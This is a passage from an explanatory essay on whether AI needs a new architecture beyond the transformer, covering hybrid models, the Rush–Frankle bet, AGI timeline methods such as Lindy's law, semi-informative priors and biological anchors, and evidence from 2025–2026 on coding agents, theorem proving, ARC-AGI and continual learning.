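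A fixed-size memory still cannot keep every detail of a long text. Many developers therefore build hybrids, in which most layers use a running memory and the rest use ordinary attention. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) examines which tokens are predicted better by each of two open models, the transformer Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. Ai2, the non-profit institute that makes both, says that the hybrid does best on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on words that require keeping track of a situation, such as which person a pronoun refers to. Its lead almost disappears when the next words repeat an earlier passage exactly, because attention can look them up.

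Diffusion language models, such as the LLaDA model that Dubach describes, refine a whole passage over several rounds. LLaDA does this with a transformer, so it is a new way of training a model and producing text with an existing architecture.

| Design | How information moves between tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with mixtures of experts | Attention in every layer | DeepSeek-V3 |
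| Hybrid | Running memory in most layers, attention in the rest | Qwen3-Next, Olmo Hybrid |
| State-space model | Running memory only | Mamba |
| Diffusion language model | Usually attention in every layer, over the whole passage at once | LLaDA |

The leading open-weight models of early 2026 were divided between the first two designs. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 kept the layout of Qwen3-Next, with attention in one layer out of four. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, kept attention in every layer but let each token attend only to selected earlier tokens. Some developers have also returned to full attention. MiniMax, another Chinese company, used linear attention in most layers of MiniMax-01 but dropped it for its M2 model in October 2025.

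Other mechanisms have partly replaced attention since 2017, but none has replaced it entirely. Hybrids can reach a lower loss than transformers and need much less compute to run on long texts, but no published comparison shows them beating transformers by as much as transformers beat LSTMs. A lead that large might appear only at a scale that open developers can't afford to test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the full designs of their best models, so outsiders cannot rule out that one of them has already found a better architecture.

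### The Rush–Frankle wager

Two researchers have bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, bet that it would, and Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, bet against it.

Rush explained his choice in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast. S4, an early state-space model, had impressed him, and he wanted to believe that someone in a small lab could still find something radically new. He had also prepared a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years and concluded that nothing important had. Code from 2017 was still close to what people used.

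Even then, in October 2022, he said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." He called it as much a bet on the sociology of science as on language processing. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so companies avoid risky changes, and chip makers design their hardware for the architecture everybody already uses. If he loses, that will be good evidence that nobody displaced the transformer in nine years, but much weaker evidence that no better design exists.

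The odds favour Frankle. Traders on Manifold's play-money market *Is attention all you need?* gave his side a 64% chance on 19 April 2026. A similar Metaculus question stood at 98% in November 2025, with only 19 forecasters. The Metaculus question uses the term "transformer models", which sounds narrower than "Transformer-like", so its figure should be the lower one. The difference more likely comes from thin trading or from worry about how the bettors will rule. One Manifold trader stopped betting against transformers after concluding that researchers would mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning instead.

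The most likely dispute is over what counts as "Transformer-like". According to a comment on the Manifold page, Rush has said that a mixture of experts counts if the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which combines Mamba layers with attention, but only other traders responded, with their own opinions. In 2022, Rush was unsure whether a diffusion model built mostly from attention would count and said he would have to discuss it with Frankle.

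A separate market on Manifold asks whether the first AGI will be a transformer, and stood at 44% in February 2026. Under its rules, a model is a transformer if it moves information between tokens mainly through attention. Linear attention counts as attention, while recurrence and state-space operations do not. But linear attention with a running total is a form of recurrence, so engineers can describe the same layer either way. If the first AGI is a hybrid with three such layers for every layer of ordinary attention, people who predicted a new architecture and people who predicted a transformer may both claim to have been right.

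## How to put a date on a breakthrough nobody has made

People who think AGI needs another invention as large as the transformer have no trend line to extend, because researchers have fully replaced the leading architecture only once in the measured record of language models. Forecasters have still estimated dates, using the time since the last breakthrough, the difficulty of similar projects, a count of past insights, and the rate at which better algorithms save computation. Their median estimates range from 2035 to after the year 3000.

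### Lindy's law

Lindy's law, named after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long shows would run, holds that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. Scott Alexander applied it in Astral Codex Ten to the wait for a new paradigm. If the last comparable advance came T years ago, then

chance of waiting more than t further years = T/(T + t)

The formula follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the interval between the last advance and the next. The remaining wait exceeds t years only if the T years since the last advance make up less than T/(T + t) of the whole interval. This has probability T/(T + t), because a random moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval. The advance therefore has a 25% chance of arriving within T/3 years, a 50% chance within T years (the median), and a 75% chance within 3T years.

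| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

Alexander stresses the 25% dates. He argues that even people who think AGI needs another shift of this size should give that shift a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, about as long as believers in language models expect AGI to take. He does not mention the last column, where the same formula gives a 25% chance that the next such shift comes after 2053.

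Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* defends the method as suitable for somebody who knows nothing else about a process. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, a passer-by shouldn't expect an eruption within the hour, but one is quite likely if the sign says ten minutes ago.

Alexander describes the law as predicting how long a process will continue "on average", which could mean the median or the mean. His figures use the median, which makes the mean wait infinite because the chance of a long wait falls too slowly as the wait gets longer. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which concerns how long signals from alien technology might last, uses the mean instead, and the chance falls faster. If the mean further wait equals the time already elapsed, T, the chance of waiting more than t further years is (T/(T + t))². For the transformer, the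 median wait is then 3.7 years instead of nine.

The physicist Carlton Caves raises a more basic objection in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), which examines the same formula that the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell twenty years later. But Gott's rule also gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

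Half of all things in progress are less than halfway through. Caves traced the error to the next step, when the observer learns how old a particular thing is. Learning that it has lasted eight years only rules out shorter lifetimes, so the forecast then depends on how likely the observer originally thought each longer lifetime was. For example, an excited atom with a known, constant chance of decaying each minute has the same expected remaining lifetime however long it has already survived.

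Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, concluded that Gott's rule suits only things with "no identifiable time scales". One of his examples is the Chicago White Sox, who in 1996 had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, the year they did win. If they had the same chance as every other team each year, about one in thirty, their chance of winning by then would be 26%.

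So Lindy's law is reasonable for AI only if the wait itself is the main evidence about how often breakthroughs come. Each year without a breakthrough moves its median date two years later, so its forecasts are longest just before a breakthrough. In 2009, counting from the multi-layer network of 1967, it would have given modern deep learning a 2% chance of arriving the next year. In 1968, it would also have given a 2% chance to a wait as long as the one that followed. The wait that began with the transformer is still going on, because almost every leading model of 2026 contains one somewhere, according to TheSequence, a newsletter on AI.

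### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson asks when a person would expect AGI if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that it had not yet produced AGI. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

He treats each year since the field's founding conference in 1956 as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. Every failure is evidence that the chance is low. How fast the estimate falls depends on the "virtual successes", which measure how firmly the forecaster held the original estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example in which the first estimate is 1 in 100. After a hundred failures, it falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success but only to 1 in 110 with ten. Davidson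 mostly uses one, which gives

chance of success next year = 1/(n + 1/f)

where n is the number of failures so far and f is the chance of success in the first year. With 64 failures by the end of 2020 and f = 1/300, the chance for 2021 was 1/(64 + 300), or 0.27%. For a longer period, one multiplies the yearly chances of failure. From 2021 to 2036 these are

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

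which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. The middle terms cancel, and the result has the form of Lindy's law with T = 363. Davidson's method therefore amounts to Lindy's law plus 299 imaginary years of failure, which stand for how hard AGI looked before anyone started. Without more information, the median would fall in the 2380s.

The choice of f therefore matters most. Laplace's version of the rule sets it at one half, which makes T only 65 and gives a 20% chance by 2036. But it implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. To find a more sensible value, Davidson listed 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had set out to achieve. Their median completion time was 75 years. Taken at face value, that suggests an f of about 1/76, but a list of successes omits the fields that are still trying. His 1/300 gives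 a field a 25% chance of succeeding within a century, and he considers anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 plausible.

He also defined trials by effort instead of time. In one version, each 1% rise in total researcher-years is a trial. In another, each 1% rise in the computation used to train the largest model is a trial. Quadrupling that computation in a year adds 139 trials, so rapid growth raises the forecast probability.

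| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combines the three versions and allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. He estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2036 are 1% and 18%.

Decades of failure are a weak reason to expect AGI late. At f = 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. A very low forecast has to come from believing at the outset that AGI would take many centuries.

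The method leaves out what AI can now do. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. The omission probably makes them too low now that AI can finish some software tasks that take a person about a working week.

The formula can also estimate when a new architecture will arrive. Someone who starts counting in 2017 and thinks the field had a one-in-ten chance in the first year of an advance as large as the transformer would now put next year's chance at 1/(9 + 10), or about 5%, with a median wait of 18 years. If the first-year chance was one in four, the median wait is 12 years. Lindy's law gives a median of nine years because it makes no allowance for initial difficulty.

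### Counting insights

The Median Group, a small research group, built a model in 2018 on the assumption that AI advances by accumulating insights, meaning discoveries that improve results without extra resources. Epoch AI, in a review of timeline models, describes the procedure. The modellers listed past discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945. They then asked what share of the necessary insights people already have. If that share is p,

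years to wait = insights so far × (1/p − 1) ÷ insights per year

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have made 100 such insights and add one a year. If those are 90% of the insights AGI needs, 11 remain and the wait is 11 years. At 50% the wait is 100 years, and at 10% it is 900 years.

Nobody knows p, so the model uses a probability distribution for it. Users can enter their own or choose a Pareto distribution, the family of curves to which Lindy's law belongs. The Pareto distribution leaves a large chance that people have found only a tiny share. Epoch AI's review reports that the model gives a 4% chance of AGI or transformative AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000.

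The guess about p can change the answer a hundredfold, while the rate, which comes from counting real discoveries, might be wrong by a factor of two or three. The count therefore contributes little, though it looks more empirical than choosing f. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, since easy discoveries may run out or extra researchers may speed things up. Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each, and gave this one 3%, Davidson's 28% and Cotra's 50%.

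### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report avoids dating any particular breakthrough. It estimates how much computation would be needed to train a transformative model, then asks when a developer could afford it. The "anchors" are comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime or the computation evolution used to produce that brain. They range from about 10^24 to 10^52 operations. New algorithms enter as a steady fall in the requirement, so the basic calculation is

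years to wait = log(computation required ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Cotra's median was about 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review of her forecast on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander attributes her error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7x a year. She suspected that progress on a transformative model would be slower, because nobody could measure it directly, and effectively used 1.3x. Epoch AI later estimated the gain at 3x a year.

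A saving of 1.3x a year compounds to 14x over ten years, and 3x a year to 59,000x. Computation itself also grew somewhat faster than Cotra expected, so effective compute rose by 10.7x a year instead of 3.6x. For a gap of twelve powers of ten, roughly what Alexander has in mind, the formula gives 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster, or 2042 and 2032 counting from 2020. Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which lets AI speed up research, originally gave 2043. When John Crox entered the measured growth rates, it gave 2030.

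Cotra had admitted to spending less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The forecast therefore depended largely on one growth rate from one paper, although it appears to depend on neuroscience and evolution.

She distinguished steady improvement from breakthroughs that turn an impossible training run into a feasible one, but only steady improvement has a halving time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, objected that a paradigm shift would not fit into such a calculation. He expected that if existing methods needed until the 2050s, people would find other methods first. Alexander thinks the smooth approach has held up so far, since no such shift has occurred.

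That success is weaker evidence about future breakthroughs than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gain in pretraining methods up to 2023. A steady rate fitted to that record partly averages one rare invention with the years companies spent scaling it up. Extending the rate assumes either that the current architecture can still improve a lot or that researchers will replace it soon enough to keep up the pace.

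The forecasts are very different. The figures for AGI and transformative AI come from Epoch AI's review, and the Lindy figures are calculated from the formula.

| Method | Event | Median | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, from the transformer | Another advance as large | 2035 | 73% |
| Lindy's law, from deep learning | Another advance as large | 2042 | 60% |
| Biological anchors | Transformative AI | 2052 | 47% |
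| Semi-informative priors | AGI | After 2100 | 11% |
| Insights model | AGI | After 3000 | 8% |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from differences in which event is being dated. Alexander's dates are for one large advance, which might be the wrong one or leave other problems unsolved. They are also dates for AGI only if exactly one advance is missing, the next large advance is that one, and companies can use it almost immediately.

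### One missing step or several

The last four landmarks on Alexander's list, from deep learning in 2010 to extended reasoning in 2024, are 4.7 years apart on average. As an illustration, suppose that breakthroughs keep arriving at random at that average rate, and that every one of them supplies something AGI needs. The chance of none in t years is then e^(−t/4.7), which falls to one half after 3.2 years. For several steps, the chance that at least one is still missing after t years is

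e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + …), with x = t/4.7

and with as many terms in the brackets as there are missing steps.

| Missing steps | Median wait | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 66% | 88% |
| 2 | 8 years | 29% | 63% |
| 3 | 12 years | 9% | 36% |
| 6 | 26 years | 0.1% | 2% |

The second breakthrough adds more to the median wait than the first, and the chance of finishing within five years drops from about two in three to less than one in ten as the number needed rises from one to three. Forecasts of "a few breakthroughs" can therefore require quite different preparations. Demis Hassabis talks of one or two, and by October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years. At the historical pace, one breakthrough has a 47% chance of arriving within three years, and two have a 14% chance. Past gaps alone would not produce his date, but it makes sense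 if he thinks the work is already well advanced or that scaling may make some of it unnecessary.

The calculation assumes that researchers work on the missing steps one at a time. If a separate group worked on each step from today, each with an average wait of 4.7 years, the median would be 3, 6 and 7 years for one, two and three steps. But if, on average, AGI needs only half of the breakthroughs the field makes, the original medians double to about 6, 16 and 25 years.

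Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, their estimates were within a factor of two of his simpler model's, because they don't specify how many steps are already complete and only one may remain. Someone who is sure that exactly three steps remain should therefore expect a longer wait than these models imply.

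### Who chooses the landmarks

The 4.7-year average comes from a list that starts in 2010. Alexander's full list also includes the multi-layer network of 1967, and counting the 43-year gap that followed raises the average to 14 years and the median waits to about 10, 24 and 38 years. The gap could be left out because computers were too slow for most of it, but leaving it out means assuming that nothing similar will delay the next idea.

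Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* lists nearly the same four landmarks but dates deep learning to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. That shortens the average gap to four years. It also dates training on human feedback to a 2022 OpenAI paper, although researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published the basic method in 2017. With the earlier date, human feedback arrived in the same year as the transformer, seven years before reasoning models. The essay's full title adds that there are "only new datasets". If that is right, the gaps between these landmarks don't measure how often new ideas arrive.

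The Median Group's list of the insights behind current AI goes much further back. *More Insight Timelines* notes that it begins in China's Han dynasty, around two thousand years ago. A list that long must contain many small steps, so more of them probably remain, and the time per step isn't comparable with that of a list of larger steps. Combining the rate from one list with the number of missing steps from another therefore gives a meaningless date. Hassabis's "one or two" may well differ in size from Alexander's landmarks.

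Even if everyone accepted Alexander's dates, three gaps would be very little data. If breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant rate, the standard 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from 1.9 to 23 years. For three missing steps, the median wait could then be anywhere from 5 to 60 years.

The two ways of using the list also conflict, because Lindy's law is for cases with no known time scale, and the 4.7-year average is a time scale. Someone who trusts the average should ignore how long ago the transformer appeared, as with the excited atom. Anyone who doesn't trust it can use Lindy's law, but has to accept the long tail.

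### More researchers and harder ideas

The calculations in calendar years all assume that a breakthrough is as likely in 2026 as it was in 2017, although far more people now work on AI. Suppose research effort has grown by 20% a year since the transformer, and that each hour of work has the same chance of producing the next such breakthrough. If we apply Lindy's law to effort instead of time, the median date is when researchers will have done as much work again as they have done since 2017. At the same growth rate, that takes 3.2 years instead of nine. If growth stopped today, it would take 4.4 years, which is still less than nine because so much of the past work is recent.

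The assumption that each hour of work has the same chance of success is optimistic. Davidson's version with researcher-years has that chance fall as work accumulates, because each trial requires a 1% rise in the total. Once the total has doubled, a trial takes twice as much work. If the total grows by a steady percentage each year, the number of trials per year stays constant, and counting calendar years gives the right answer after all. Alexander expects roughly this balance in most fields. He thinks AI will progress faster because its workforce has grown unusually fast and AI itself will help with the search, so he calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound" on the wait.

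That description is overstated, because most of those researchers are improving transformers. If new ideas are getting harder to find faster than effort on alternatives is growing, the wait could easily exceed the median predicted by Lindy's law.

### From invention to full use

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Adding that delay once to the illustration raises the median from 3 years to 8 for one missing step, and from 12 to 17 for three. If researchers had to scale up each invention fully before they could see what was still missing, three steps would take about 27 years.

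Alexander would add much less time, because he thinks that if somebody invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computation to train models the size of a human brain.

Other delays partly support his view. The LSTM was published in 1997, but Google did not use it in its speech recognition service until 2015 or in its translation service until 2016. ChatGPT came five years after the 2017 paper on training with human feedback. Researchers at Google showed in early 2022 that language models do better when they write out their reasoning, and OpenAI released o1 less than three years later. The delays have shortened as computation has become plentiful. But human feedback and written reasoning were additions to models that companies already had, so their shorter delays are a poor guide to how long a full replacement would take.

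Adding the whole delay to the waits in the illustration could also count some of it twice. Alexander dates the transformer by its invention but chatbots and reasoning by the products that made them famous, so some of the gaps in the list already include development time.

Dating an invention by its success also makes it hard to tell whether the invention already exists. In 2018, OpenAI and Google both built language models from transformers, but few people would then have named the transformer as the main step towards general AI. The next step may likewise be in a paper already published, perhaps on state-space models or LeCun's JEPA. If so, an estimate based on Lindy's law starts from the wrong year, and only the delay before full use remains.

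## Whether missing abilities arrived without a new architecture

All these estimates assume that today's models lack abilities that only a major invention can supply. Critics have named several such abilities, sometimes with dates, so their claims can be checked against later progress. Between late 2025 and late 2026, language models became able to finish long programming jobs, prove major theorems and master unfamiliar puzzle games. They made much less progress at learning on the job and running a business.

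### Long programming jobs

In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel (2025) asked Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, what kept AI agents from doing useful work. Karpathy replied that nobody would hire an agent as an employee or an intern, because "they just don't work". He said they weren't intelligent enough, used computers badly, and did not remember what people told them. He thought fixing all this would take about ten years.

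He was drawing on his recent work on nanochat. He had written his own code to coordinate eight processors during training, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard version. He found them good at routine code but little help with anything unusual, and he thought the industry was overselling "slop".

Karpathy's estimate of ten years was a rough guess based on about 15 years of watching AI predictions succeed or fail. He called the problems difficult but tractable and did not say that agents needed a new architecture. He guessed that the AI of 2035 would still be a giant neural network that learns by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. Other guests on Patel's podcast that autumn thought bigger changes were needed. By Wiblin's summary, they thought agents would have to become a hundred times more reliable, learn continually, grow up the way animals do, or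 receive some other major architectural improvement.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November. Over the following weeks, tens of thousands of programmers reported that they could leave it to work on substantial projects, and some posted whole games that it had built in 10 or 20 hours from one short request. Karpathy also changed his mind. According to Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026), he wrote in late December that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and that he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine the new tools properly. The Decoder reported that he thought the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". Willison (2026) quotes him as saying in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

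Coding agents became useful to Karpathy in December, about ten weeks after he said in October that agents would need ten years. But he was describing something like a new intern, who can do many kinds of office work and remembers instructions. The December agents met that standard only in programming, and even there they did not learn from one project to the next.

Wiblin credits scaling and reinforcement learning, which needs automatic feedback that programming provides. Companies also had strong reasons to work on programming first, because programmers are expensive and better coding agents speed up the companies' own research.

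Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) had given a more specific explanation in January. Many people had hoped that models that learned to reason about mathematics and code would improve at everything else too, but during 2025 it became clear that better reasoning did not enable them to book a flight or organise an event. If agents were now succeeding at long jobs, Wiblin said, that was because Anthropic had trained them on such jobs directly. Neither explanation involves a new architecture, but Wiblin's gives less reason to expect reliability to spread from programming to other work.

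Models may also have improved because they spent more time thinking. In January, Wiblin attributed more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every question. If agents had managed longer jobs mainly by thinking longer, they would soon have cost more than people. By July he had partly withdrawn the argument, because Redwood Research had found that a successful run still cost about 3% of what a person would charge, even as the jobs got longer. The models were using much more computation largely because they were doing bigger jobs.

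### New theorems

Language models have read far more mathematics than any mathematician, but for years they discovered nothing important by combining what they had read. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls asking Dario Amodei to explain this about two years earlier, when models could barely solve any high-school competition problems.

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about the unit distance problem, which is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with points one unit apart has 180 such pairs, and in larger grids the number approaches two pairs per point. Erdős showed in 1946 that a grid with well-chosen spacing does somewhat better, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that.

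According to Wiblin, the model listed the ways someone might disprove the conjecture and worked through them until only one remained. It was a general-purpose language model and used no mathematical software. Mathematicians suggested that no person had done this before because most of them believed the conjecture and few were trying to refute it, the proof needed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics, and the work was very tedious. One mathematician had started on the same approach and given up.

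Wiblin saw the result as ambiguous evidence about AGI. He said in July that AI had not yet brought the renaissance in mathematics he had once expected, but it did so within months. By Patel's count, AI has now settled hundreds of important questions, and OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took 88 hours. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The Lean proof was originally 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000.

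These results disprove the claim that language models can only repeat or rearrange what people have already worked out. They don't rule out a narrower criticism from Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes as saying there is "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields of mathematics. Wiblin made a similar point in July. He said he would have been more impressed by a sudden insight that changed how people saw a problem, because nobody trains models to have such insights and the ability might carry over to economics or AI research.

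Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the ability Ord says it lacks. This is a good reason not to treat that ability as a requirement for important discoveries, but it doesn't show that AI could do the work Ord describes, such as inventing a field like topology.

Models appear to have improved at mathematics for much the same reasons as at programming, since mathematics also offers automatic feedback. They also have wide knowledge and keep working where a person would get bored. OpenAI has not said how much computation it used on the unit distance problem, so outsiders can't tell how much of the result came from a better model and how much from many attempts.

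### Unfamiliar puzzles

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, but in the summer of 2026 it did badly at simple puzzle games from Chollet's ARC-AGI tests. In June 2024, when Chollet and Mike Knoop launched a prize contest for solving the tests, they announced that progress towards AGI had stalled and needed new ideas.

The first two versions of ARC-AGI are coloured-grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* contrasts these passive puzzles with ARC-AGI-3, which puts an agent into turn-based games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the agent has to explore to learn how the game works, build a model that predicts what will happen, decide what the goal is, and plan how to reach it. The games require only very basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

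| Version | Result | System | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | GPT-4o | 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | o3, with very heavy computation | December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | Contest winner | 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Contest winner | December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, setup that keeps its reasoning | September 2026 |
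| ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | Contest winner | December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra, setup that keeps its reasoning | December 2026 |

The contest figures and the final GPT-6.2 score come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Contest entries must run offline, so they can't use a leading company's model over the internet. Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and "test-time adaptation", in which a system adjusts itself to a puzzle while solving it. Chollet had recommended search over symbolic programs, so the contest partly supports his ideas about method.

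The two September scores for GPT-6 Astra differ because of what the model could remember. In the standard setup, it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other setup preserved its reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it grew long. With reasoning effort set to "high" in both, the change raised the score from 54.8% to 99.9% and cut the cost from about $41,000 to $19,000.

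OpenAI had already found this with the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two settings switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. Much of the difficulty had come from how the test handled the models' memory, but someone who had seen only the official results could easily have concluded that language models needed a new architecture to learn an unfamiliar game.

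GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. On 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person. LeCun has said that agents built on language models can't predict the results of their actions, but in these games GPT-6 Astra made its own world model in text. He could fairly reply that a small grid with fixed rules is much easier to describe in text than a real place such as a kitchen.

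Chollet's own measure of intelligence also takes prior experience into account, which a count of actions does not. GPT-6 Astra had learned from far more text than any human player, and OpenAI may have trained it on similar games. ARC Prize kept the test games off its public site, which prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train it on games like them.

### Learning on the job

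A model that masters a game in one session still has to start again in the next. In June, Patel (2025) argued that this was the main reason companies could not use language models as they use employees. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next one written advice. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce his podcast, and found that they could pick up his preferences partway through a session but lost them when it ended.

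He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was a video editor who, after six months, understands what he likes and what works for his audience.

Some arithmetic from Patel's conversation with Karpathy helps explain the difference between learning within a session and lasting learning. Meta's Llama 3 has a version with 70 billion weights, which developers trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight,

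70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token

When the same model reads a text during a session, it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token, about 35 million times as much as it keeps per token from training. Karpathy therefore compares what a model learned in training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text it is currently reading to working memory. The comparison is rough, because much of what a model stores during a session is redundant, but it fits Patel's experience of models that become useful partway through a session and then forget everything.

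Karpathy thinks that people move some of what they learned during the day into lasting memory while they sleep, and that language models have no equivalent. A company could imitate this by having the model review its recent work and write practice material about it, then training a small set of extra weights for each user on that material. That would need a new training procedure but not necessarily a new architecture.

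Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research likewise replied to Patel that the gap was a matter of degree. He thought people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each experience, but he saw both improving. He thought ordinary extra training would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies hadn't made it easy to use. One *AI 2027* co-author gave an even chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected AI to speed up the research.

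In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described a dinner at which a biologist said that AI would struggle to tell whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that this was easy to train for. Patel thought the answer missed the point, because a person can learn hundreds of small tasks like this without a separate training run for each. He predicted that companies would release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and that reaching human level would take another five to ten years.

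In November 2026 he still considered the problem unsolved. He writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". It is therefore too early to judge his 2032 date, but the expectation that agents in general would take a decade now looks much too cautious for programming.

By then Patel had nevertheless shortened his overall timeline. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but in November he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. The results in mathematics had persuaded him that AI would soon match the best AI researchers, and he expected it to make the remaining advances. Eleven months earlier, he had called it "super implausible" that AI without a child's ability to learn would discover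 how to build AGI. He shortened his timeline because he now expects AI to find the missing ability, not because he thinks present models have acquired it.

### Messy work with slow feedback

Karpathy also complained to Patel that reinforcement learning extracts very little from each attempt, which he described as "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may reason for pages about a problem, but the only feedback it gets is whether its final answer is right. If it is, training reinforces every step that led to the answer, including the mistaken ones.

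A verdict of right or wrong contains at most one bit of information, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens yields at most 0.0001 bits per token. The model gets the full bit only if success and failure were equally likely. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, it gets an average of 0.08 bits per attempt. In programming, a company can make up for getting so little information per attempt by running huge numbers of them, but it can't run thousands of real cafés for a year to see which ones survive.

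Wiblin reviewed tests of such work in July 2026.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified tasks from 44 professions | AI graders preferred a human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, while a good human player could probably make over $60,000 |
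| AI Village | Carry out real projects, such as organising an event | $2,000 raised for charity; 23 people at an event in a park |
| Café in Stockholm | Manage staff, supplies and permits | Bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| Shop in San Francisco | Choose stock and run the business | Bank balance down from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |
| AA-Briefcase | Do a month's office work from thousands of disorganised files | The best model, Fable, completed everything in about 3% of tasks |

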